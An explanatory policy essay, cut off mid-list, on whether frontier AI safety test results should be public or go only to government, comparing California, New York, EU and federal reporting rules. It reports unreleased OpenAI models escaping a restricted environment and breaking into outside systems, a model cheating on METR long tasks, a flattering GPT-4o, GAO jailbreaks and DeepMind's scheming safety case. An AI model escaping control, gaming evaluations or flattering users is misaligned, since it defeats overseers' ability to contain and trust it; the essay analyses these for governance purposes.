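# Should Frontier AI Safety Results Be Public or Go Only to Government?

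## What is reported about frontier AI risks, and who can receive it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that build them test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users. Some governments also run their own tests. The results matter to many people outside the companies, and nobody has settled who should see them. A company can publish them for anyone to read and criticise, or send them to a public body that keeps them confidential. Intermediate options include redacted reports and arrangements that let selected outsiders see more than the public does.

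In late 2026 the British and American governments differ sharply in what they publish about frontier AI risks. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, published a report on how two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network that its builders had tried to make secure. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's CAISI, has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025 and CAISSI by November 2026. The White House also runs a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to their most advanced models. Neither side has to release the results or even say that a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

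Bills now circulating in Congress would send safety information to different recipients. Two House members introduced one on 10 November that would require developers to give the National Security Agency their models and safety test information before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has drafted its own bill. Its main requirements are public reports on new models, regular reviews by registered outside evaluators, and reports of major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that both parties support binding rules of some kind, but that divided government leaves their scope and timing uncertain.

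### What an evaluation produces

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. A model may be capable of causing extreme harm without having any propensity to do so, so ability and behaviour need separate tests (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*). One UK AISI safeguard test measures how long its specialists take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the British science department (DSIT).

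Each of these tests involves a set of tasks, a score, the conditions under which testers obtained it, and a judgement that somebody draws from the score. UK AISI's December test, Zero Energy, illustrates all four well because so much of it is public.

The task was to take control of the research section of a fictional company's network by recovering the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models started on a machine with access to the network but no login details for the company's systems, and that the testers gave them only the objective. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

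Even a score this clean can be reported in different ways. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, but the Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* gave the time of the fastest run, just over five hours.

Test reports also describe the conditions. In this test, UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it, its software patches dated from before September 2026, and one Windows protection for stored credentials was off. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services more easily than the designers had intended. Another condition is the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a model may use. When UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on earlier networks, it allowed 100 million tokens, and performance was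 still rising at that limit.

Two British bodies drew judgements from the Zero Energy score. UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because more money or better tools might have improved the results. The National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British ones, and it told organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Anyone would need to know the test conditions to get from a score of "12 out of 12" to that advice.

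Developers usually present their own evaluations in a system card, the report that they publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

### Results, indicators and thresholds

Zero Energy produced a result for particular models at a particular moment, whereas a risk indicator is a quantity tracked over time because a change in it signals a change in risk. UK AISI tracks an indicator it calls the cyber time horizon, which is the length of cyber task that the best models can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes two later models that significantly outperformed the faster trend.

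The revision makes a large difference over a year. A horizon that doubles every 8 months grows by a factor of 2<sup>12/8</sup>, or about 2.8, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows by a factor of almost 6. A defender planning a year ahead would prepare quite differently under the two estimates, and no single test score could have revealed the difference. The February estimate also assumes a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without a limit, the measured horizon could rise simply because the testers used more tokens.

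A threshold is the level of an indicator at which a developer or government has said it will act. Tests can show that a model has reached a threshold, but the developer or government chooses where to set it. For example, Diario TI reports that OpenAI places both Astra models at the "critical" level for cyber risk in its safety framework.

### Results with and without safeguards

Before selling a model, developers train it to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them. Pre-mitigation results come from tests without these safeguards, and post-mitigation results come from tests with them.

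Suppose testers ask a model 100 questions about making a chemical weapon. Without safeguards, it answers 70 correctly. With safeguards, it refuses 95 and answers 4 of the other 5 correctly. If the company publishes only the score of 4, the model looks harmless, although anyone who steals it or finds a jailbreak may get close to 70 correct answers. If the company publishes only the score of 70, readers may be alarmed by a product that ordinary users can hardly misuse.

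Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should report results from before and after safeguards are added, because each combination calls for a different response. A model that has no dangerous abilities and reliably refuses harmful requests is probably safe even for open release, where anyone can download it. If it has no dangerous abilities but refuses poorly, it may be safe today, but its developer needs better safeguards before building something stronger. A model that has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably may be acceptable in a product that the company runs on its own computers, if the company protects the model from theft. A model that has dangerous abilities and refuses poorly should not be deployed until its safeguards improve.

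One study measured both ability and compliance in models from 2024. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge of hazardous chemistry, answering 70 to 75 percent of questions correctly. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 percent, so a report on ability alone would have made the two look alike. The compliance test had just 39 questions. The researchers also had no access to versions without safeguards, so they had to estimate the underlying ability from multiple-choice questions mild enough that the released models would answer them.

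Test results for models with and without safeguards are both best read as minimums, because testers may miss some of what an unprotected model can do and cannot try every jailbreak on a protected one. A model without safeguards may not exist until the developer makes one specially, because companies often train models to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time.

The Zero Energy scores are pre-mitigation results. OpenAI responded that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. This response is consistent with everything UK AISI published. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged.

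### Four kinds of reader

A hypothetical case shows why it matters who receives safety results. A company tests its new model, Heron, on 40 tasks that each require breaking into a simulated office network. Heron completes 26 of them (65 percent) without safeguards and 2 (5 percent) with them. The company has a rule that if Heron scores above 60 percent without safeguards, only customers the company has checked will be offered the model's cyber abilities. The testers also find from the transcripts that nine of the 26 successes used the same trick against a popular brand of firewall, and its maker does not know about the trick.

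The safety team writes all this up. What each reader then gets might look like this:

| | Public, in full | Public, with redactions | Vetted outsiders | Government alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token budget and other conditions | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| The 40 tasks and the transcripts | Yes | No | In confidence | Yes |
| The firewall trick | Yes | No | Perhaps | Yes |
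| Heron without safeguards, for retesting | No | No | Sometimes | Often |
| What everyone else learns | Everything published | Everything published | The outsiders' conclusions, if the company lets them publish | Nothing, unless the government decides otherwise |

Full publication would let any security researcher point out that, say, half of the 40 tasks were too easy, but it would also give criminals the firewall trick. One way to avoid this is to tell the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. In July 2025 CAISI found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI described the attack publicly that September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a post about finding and fixing such flaws together.

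Evaluators can also publish a report with the dangerous details removed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO bypassed the safeguards of all four and obtained usable information for an attack from each in less than 12 hours. The public version, released on 18 November, leaves out the prompts, the bypass methods and which product gave which answers. GAO's Kevin Walsh cited safety as the reason for withholding the prompts and attack "recipes", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Leaving out which product gave which answers matters fairly little, since GAO itself agreed that it had run too few trials to compare the four. Leaving out the methods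 matters more, because outsiders cannot repeat the test.

Vetted outsiders are specialists whom a developer or government trusts with material it will not publish. The most often mentioned is METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Commercial testers do similar work and sometimes publish their results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39 percent on hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and no success for either model on the hardest tier. Rival developers can also receive safety information from one another as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that several leading developers founded in 2023.

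*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a mixed scheme of this kind. Only government would receive details of training runs, which are commercially sensitive. Government, other developers and independent experts would all receive safety test results, incidents and descriptions of safeguards, though a developer would receive its rivals' information only if it contributed its own. The general public would not be a recipient. Under this scheme, a competitor would learn of Heron's 65 percent before a hospital that uses the vulnerable firewall did.

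Government can usually see the most. According to CAISI's May 2026 announcement of new testing agreements, developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. Officials can then warn the firewall's maker quietly, or compare the trick with what intelligence agencies know. Whether they do depends on the government body involved. Kolt and colleagues want a government recipient to keep secrets, understand what it reads, have the power to act on it, and be independent enough to act impartially.

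"Government" also includes several bodies that may not share results with each other, such as the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House reportedly asked both companies in September 2026 to hold new models back from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A result that goes only to one government may therefore leave an allied government as uninformed as the public.

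### The test, the result and the rule

In the Heron case, the company could decide separately whether to publish the 40 tasks, the 65 percent, and the rule about 60 percent. Arguments about transparency often fail to distinguish them, though the reasons for keeping each one secret are different.

A tester who wants to publish valid scores for years has reason to keep the test tasks private, even if releasing them would pose no danger. Once the tasks are on the internet, later models may learn the answers in training, and their scores would then measure memory rather than ability.

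It is harder to justify hiding the rule for acting on a result, because it contains no attack methods unless someone adds them. Yet the American testing framework is confidential, and outsiders do not know what standards the government asks companies to meet. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House declined to produce key documents about the framework, even after a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

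The same chemistry scores, collected by Bowen and colleagues, can lead to different deployment decisions depending on the threshold for acceptable accuracy. If 60 percent accuracy is unacceptably high, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any deployment. If anything up to 80 percent is acceptable, all four models they tested might have been fit to deploy.

Publishing one part can also reveal another. If the company announces its 60 percent rule and then restricts Heron, everyone can guess that the score was above 60. If it publishes the 65 percent score but keeps the rule secret, nobody outside can tell whether it followed the rule. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies should, at a minimum, say whether a model has crossed a threshold, without giving the score. The public would then learn that Heron had passed the company's own limit, but not whether it scored 61 percent or 95.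 If the next model was also reported as "above the threshold", readers could not tell whether anything had changed.

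## What rules and commitments send to the public and what to government

Since 2023, governments have asked developers, and more recently ordered them, to publish some safety information and to send other information to officials. The main rules and commitments differ on what goes to the public and what goes to government, and some information reaches neither.

### Early commitments and a short-lived federal duty

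In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limits and the safety tests they had run. A company could leave out tests for dangerous capabilities if it thought publishing them would be irresponsible. The companies also promised to share information about risks with governments and with one another.

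President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued that October, required developers to report to the federal government but gave the public no right to see what they reported. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, and it covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run a copy) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The California and New York laws and the main federal bill all use the same 10<sup>26</sup> figure.

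At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the seventh of which deals with disclosure to both the public and government. Companies should publish how they carry out the first six commitments, which cover risk assessment, thresholds and safeguards. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share those details with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate". Each company decides what to withhold, and the commitments carry no penalty for breaking them.

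Experts at the time supported both routes. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what developers should do, and 51 replied. One statement was that developers should publish the results of their internal risk assessments, or summaries of them, and another was that they should notify a state actor before deploying a powerful model. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 statements, including these two.

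The survey is weak evidence for preferring either route. Respondents rated each statement separately, so nobody had to choose between them. Notifying a government can mean sending a single line to announce a launch, which is much less than handing over findings. The statement on publishing exempted proprietary information and details that would themselves create risk, which made it easier to endorse.

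### The main texts compared

California's SB 53 was the first American state law on frontier AI safety. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its most demanding requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

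New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law that December. The governor had negotiated changes with lawmakers, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with a text that follows California's closely, often word for word. The State Senate's statute page, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives an effective date of 1 January 2027.

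The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show the AI Office that it meets those duties in some other way. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure.

The table sets these texts beside two bills in Congress and the Paris Call, an international declaration of November 2026.

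| Text | What developers report | To whom | When | Confidential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** (in force) | Safety framework; report on each new model, with summaries of risk assessments | Public | Framework changes within 30 days; model report by deployment | No, apart from redactions |
| | Summary of risk from internal use | State Office of Emergency Services | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Yes |
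| | Critical safety incidents | The same office | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, apart from anonymised yearly totals |
| **RAISE Act** (from 1 January 2027) | The same public documents as in California | Public | As in California | No, apart from redactions |
| | Summary of risk from internal use | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Every 3 months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Yes |
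| | Critical safety incidents | The same office | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Yes, apart from anonymised yearly totals |
| **EU Code of Practice** (in force for signatories) | Full safety framework and model report | AI Office | Framework within 5 business days of adoption; model report by market release, with up to 15 business days' grace in some cases | Yes |
| | Summaries of both | Public | No fixed date | No, but required only where needed to assess or reduce risk |
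| | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes |
| **FRONTIER Act** (bill, as introduced) | Framework, model reports and yearly compliance audit | Public | Model report by deployment; audit within 30 days of receipt | No, apart from redactions |
| | Summary of risk from internal use; critical safety incidents | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in | Every 3 months; 72 hours for incidents | Yes, apart from anonymised yearly totals |
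| **AI Incident Reporting Act** (bill) | Incidents and dangerous capabilities | Commerce Department, which informs ten congressional leaders | 7 days | Yes |
| **Paris Call** (voluntary) | Non-sensitive evaluation results | Public repository | No timetable | No |

Illinois became the third state with such a law in early July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement does not start until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

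### How much the public documents have to contain

Both state laws require developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and a transparency report on each new model, which can be part of the model's system card. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

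AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires the transparency report to include "summaries" of the risk assessments and their results. In the hypothetical Heron case, the company could probably comply by writing that the model had crossed its threshold for cyber risk and that the company had restricted access in response. The report must also state how far outside evaluators took part, but it need not give the scores with and without safeguards or the number of tokens the model could use.

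The public is slightly more likely to see the company's rule for acting on a score. The framework has to cover how a developer defines and assesses its thresholds, although California does not clearly require it to state the 60 percent figure. New York's wording is a little stronger, since it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. If regulators take that difference seriously, it could become the most useful part of the New York law for outside readers.

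Developers may redact both documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what kind of material they removed and why. Neither law requires them to send the full version to the state, so a redacted result can stay inside the company. This is weaker than the arrangement the Seoul signatories accepted, in which withheld details should still go to a trusted party.

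Both laws provide some deterrent against dishonest summaries by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state can sue, and it would usually need some reason to suspect that a summary misrepresents results the state has never seen.

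Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California requires publication, while the EU's AI Act requires disclosure directly to regulators. Under the EU Code, a signatory gives the AI Office a full model report on the risks it considered, how it tested for them, what it found and why it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Officials can use these examples to check whether a headline score reflects what the model did.

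The European public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company could argue that publication adds nothing to safety because the AI Office already has the full report, and the Code does not clearly rule out that argument. Companies that publish system cards to comply with California's law have little reason to withhold them from Europeans, so that law may do more than the Code to inform the European public.

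### Models that stay inside the company

The public documents contain the least information about internal deployment. Both state laws require a transparency report when a developer "deploys" a model, which they define as making it available to a third party for use. Lending a model to an outside tester does not count as deployment. A developer could therefore use its strongest model for months to write code and run experiments without publishing anything about that model's test results.

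The public can read the section of the framework on internal use, which must cover the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Large developers send their findings only to the state, normally every three months, in a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Both states limit who may read these summaries and exempt them from public records requests.

New York's version gives officials somewhat more control. A Californian developer can set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing, whereas New York's office has to agree to one. New York's office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies, such as CAISI. California's statute expressly allows officials to pass on incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries, so a warning sign in one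 of them could stay within the state government.

The New York bill also cites the wrong section. It exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from public records requests, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. The drafters seem to have carried over California's arrangement, in which the equivalent reference is correct. The intention is clear enough, and a court would probably honour it.

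Neither law requires anything specific about AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research that produces better ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes this a central complaint in its proposals on the subject. Federal and state law requires hardly any of the information IFP wants companies to publish, such as how much of their computing power goes to experiments that AI systems designed, how often people review the work they delegate to AI, and how far internal models are ahead of released ones.

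IFP generally favours public disclosure over sending information only to the government, with exceptions for particularly sensitive material. But it would make publishing these figures voluntary and reserve legal mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. This limits its proposal, since the companies with the most alarming figures would have the strongest reasons not to publish them.

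### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models escaped a restricted environment inside the company and broke into other organisations' systems. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both list loss of control among the incidents that developers must report, but IFP observes that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose what happened.

The definitions explain most of it. A "critical safety incident" under either law is one of four things:

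- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which points back to the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

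IFP describes the July incident as an intrusion in which nobody was hurt, which rules out the two categories that depend on injury. Nothing in its account suggests catastrophic damage. Only the deception category is seriously disputable. A prosecutor could argue that models which break out of a restricted environment have subverted their developer's controls. OpenAI could reply that the models exploited technical weaknesses without deceiving anyone, or that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. IFP's reading seems better, but no court has ruled on the question.

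New York's law was not in force in July. Even if California's definition had covered the incident, OpenAI would have disclosed it in confidence to a state agency, the Office of Emergency Services. The public would first have seen it as an anonymised entry in the office's yearly report, which is due from January 2027 and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Outsiders therefore did not learn of the incident through either law.

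The EU Code has a broader trigger. Signatories must send an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one was injured. It is less clear how far this requirement covers models never released, since the AI Act's duties apply mainly to models on the European market. The report would also go to officials, not to the public.

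### The two bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would close part of this gap. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The text as introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) uses the four categories of incident from the state laws but removes the condition of death or injury, so loss of control of a model would count by itself. Under the act, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the July incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

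The bill also handles redactions differently, requiring a developer that publishes a redacted document to send the unredacted copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This would write into law the Seoul formula, under which the public sees what is safe to publish and an official sees everything. The drafting is not quite consistent, though, because a separate clause on the yearly compliance audit has developers send the Under Secretary the redacted report.

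In one respect, it would require less public disclosure than California does. A developer that supplies a model to a customer under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could delay publishing the transparency report until it deploys the model without those obligations, as long as the Commerce Department receives the report first. An intelligence agency might use a new model for a year before anyone outside government read about the model's tests. California permits redactions for national security but does not allow this delay.

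The bill adds a licensed outside verifier for the very largest developers. The verifier would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate and report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

The bill's effect on state laws is unsettled. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released a revised outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The full text of that revision was still unpublished on 29 November. Deciding which law is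 "more protective" could be difficult, because California's has no deferral for confidential deployments but allows 15 days for incident reports where the bill allows three.

The state laws remain in force for now. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal attempts to override them over the past year have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

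The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (June 2026) would send everything it covers to government, including test results as well as accidents. Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates would have seven days to report any capability that could materially help attackers against important software or infrastructure, if the scale could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. Heron's 65 percent might qualify, especially with a working trick against a popular firewall. Developers would also report models that try to evade human oversight, models that show without prompting that they can materially speed up AI research, and near misses that ended well only through luck.

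Commerce would tell ten members of Congress, who are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chairs of six committees. It would do so within 48 hours if the danger is imminent or continuing, and within 30 days otherwise. Nobody else outside the executive branch would have a right to the information. The bill exempts reports from federal, state and local disclosure laws. It also bars governments from using a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except over the reporting duty itself.

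This protection should make companies more willing to report embarrassing facts promptly. Officials could still use a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, so they could presumably warn the firewall's maker. But a regulator who learned from a report that a company's safeguards were poor would need to establish this independently before penalising it. Since the public would not see the report, a company could be candid with Commerce and face no outside pressure to change.

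Either bill would probably have brought the July incident to the attention of federal officials. Neither would have required anyone to tell the public.

### The Paris Call

The most recent agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, moves back towards publication. Several governments and companies signed it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting convened by President Macron of France. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in standard formats and to collect them in a shared public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers also promised to inform the public about the capabilities, limits and known risks of their systems, and to let qualified independent experts evaluate them.

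The repository could be valuable even if it contained only what companies already publish. Developers currently choose their own tests and how to report them, so anyone comparing two models has to work through two long system cards, and the models may have been tested under different conditions. The FRONTIER Act would require machine-readable summaries for a similar reason, while the state laws set no common format.

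If each company or government decides for itself which results are sensitive, the repository will hold only what its contributors are comfortable showing. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable and no penalties. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists the signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The British and Japanese leaders and the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, but their countries are not on that list. Britain and the United States, whose testing bodies have examined the most American frontier models before release, have therefore not promised to put any results in the repository.

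## The argument that open scrutiny catches errors

People who want more published than current rules require usually start from a practical worry: tests of AI models are often wrong, and a handful of readers will miss mistakes that a larger number would catch. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The science of testing AI models is young, so a competent team can get a result badly wrong without noticing.
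2. A single team tends to miss its own mistakes.
3. Most people with full access to the evidence work for the developer, which gains if the model looks safe.
4. A larger and more varied group of reviewers would find more of the errors.
5. Developers and governments should therefore publish their results, unless publication would do more harm than the errors.

These reasons support having more people examine the evidence, which is slightly short of showing that it should be public. A government could arrange wider review privately by asking fifty professors to sign confidentiality agreements. The argument for publication therefore requires a benefit that inviting more experts would not provide. Whether published details would help criminals is a separate question from whether scrutiny works.

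### How reliable the tests are

AI tests often contain errors, and safety tests seem to have the most. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated audit of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. About a quarter of the tasks had major flaws. The rate was 13 percent in mathematics and 42 percent in safety and alignment, the highest of any field. Flaws were more common in tests that needed a complicated environment or subtle grading, and most tests for dangerous abilities need at least one of these. An automated auditor will wrongly flag some tasks, perhaps more often where grading requires judgement, so the true gap between safety and other fields may be smaller.

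Small faults in a benchmark can change its results substantially. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark whose answer key gave "$5" as the correct answer and marked "5 dollars" wrong. It also reports that correcting a benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest among its competitors to second place.

A score can also depend on a choice with no obviously right answer. Like UK AISI, METR tracks a model's time horizon, which it defines as the length of task the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. An official who received only one of these numbers would have badly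 misunderstood the test.

METR had already found a plain mistake in its own statistics that year. Fixing it cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The post gives the full formula and tries alternatives, including one that an outsider, Gus Hamilton, had fitted to METR's data. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave answers that differed by a factor of about 1.5. This is better evidence that careful teams make mistakes than that outsiders find them. Hamilton's analysis does show that outsiders can contribute without seeing everything, since METR keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private.

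### What outside reviewers have found

Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complains in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that AI companies "do the homework and grade the homework". The same article suggests that outside experts might have spotted the gap in OpenAI's tests that let through an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. Perhaps they would have, but users noticed the flattery by talking to the model, without needing a test report.

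Google DeepMind gave outside review a better test in 2025, when it published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It reasoned that a schemer would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an understanding of its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one.

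Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's scheming inability safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes its claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone having to hide anything. The other main example, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, is weaker because it cost the firm just over $460 million, below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. DeepMind could also reply that an accident is weak evidence about sabotage, which has to get past people who are looking for it. Still, the CrowdStrike case is a serious problem for DeepMind's argument because it shows how much damage one change can do after passing ordinary checks.

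The reviewers say DeepMind's decision to publish made their work possible, but the published text left important points unclear. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model. Their review appeared in April 2026, too late to affect that decision.

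New ideas can take longer to emerge when review is confidential. A METR staff member described this on the blog Planned Obsolescence in July 2026, after running a project to inform the public about the risk of AI companies losing control of their systems. For months, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss everything the companies had disclosed. After the companies finished their redactions and the group could talk to more of its peers, "a whole host of new considerations" came up. The writer does not say whether any of them changed the conclusions. METR also had to explain in advance how each fact it wanted to publish was relevant to the risk, which left little room to discover problems nobody had thought to ask about.

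### Three proposals for more openness

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed that year, but they agreed on four measures:

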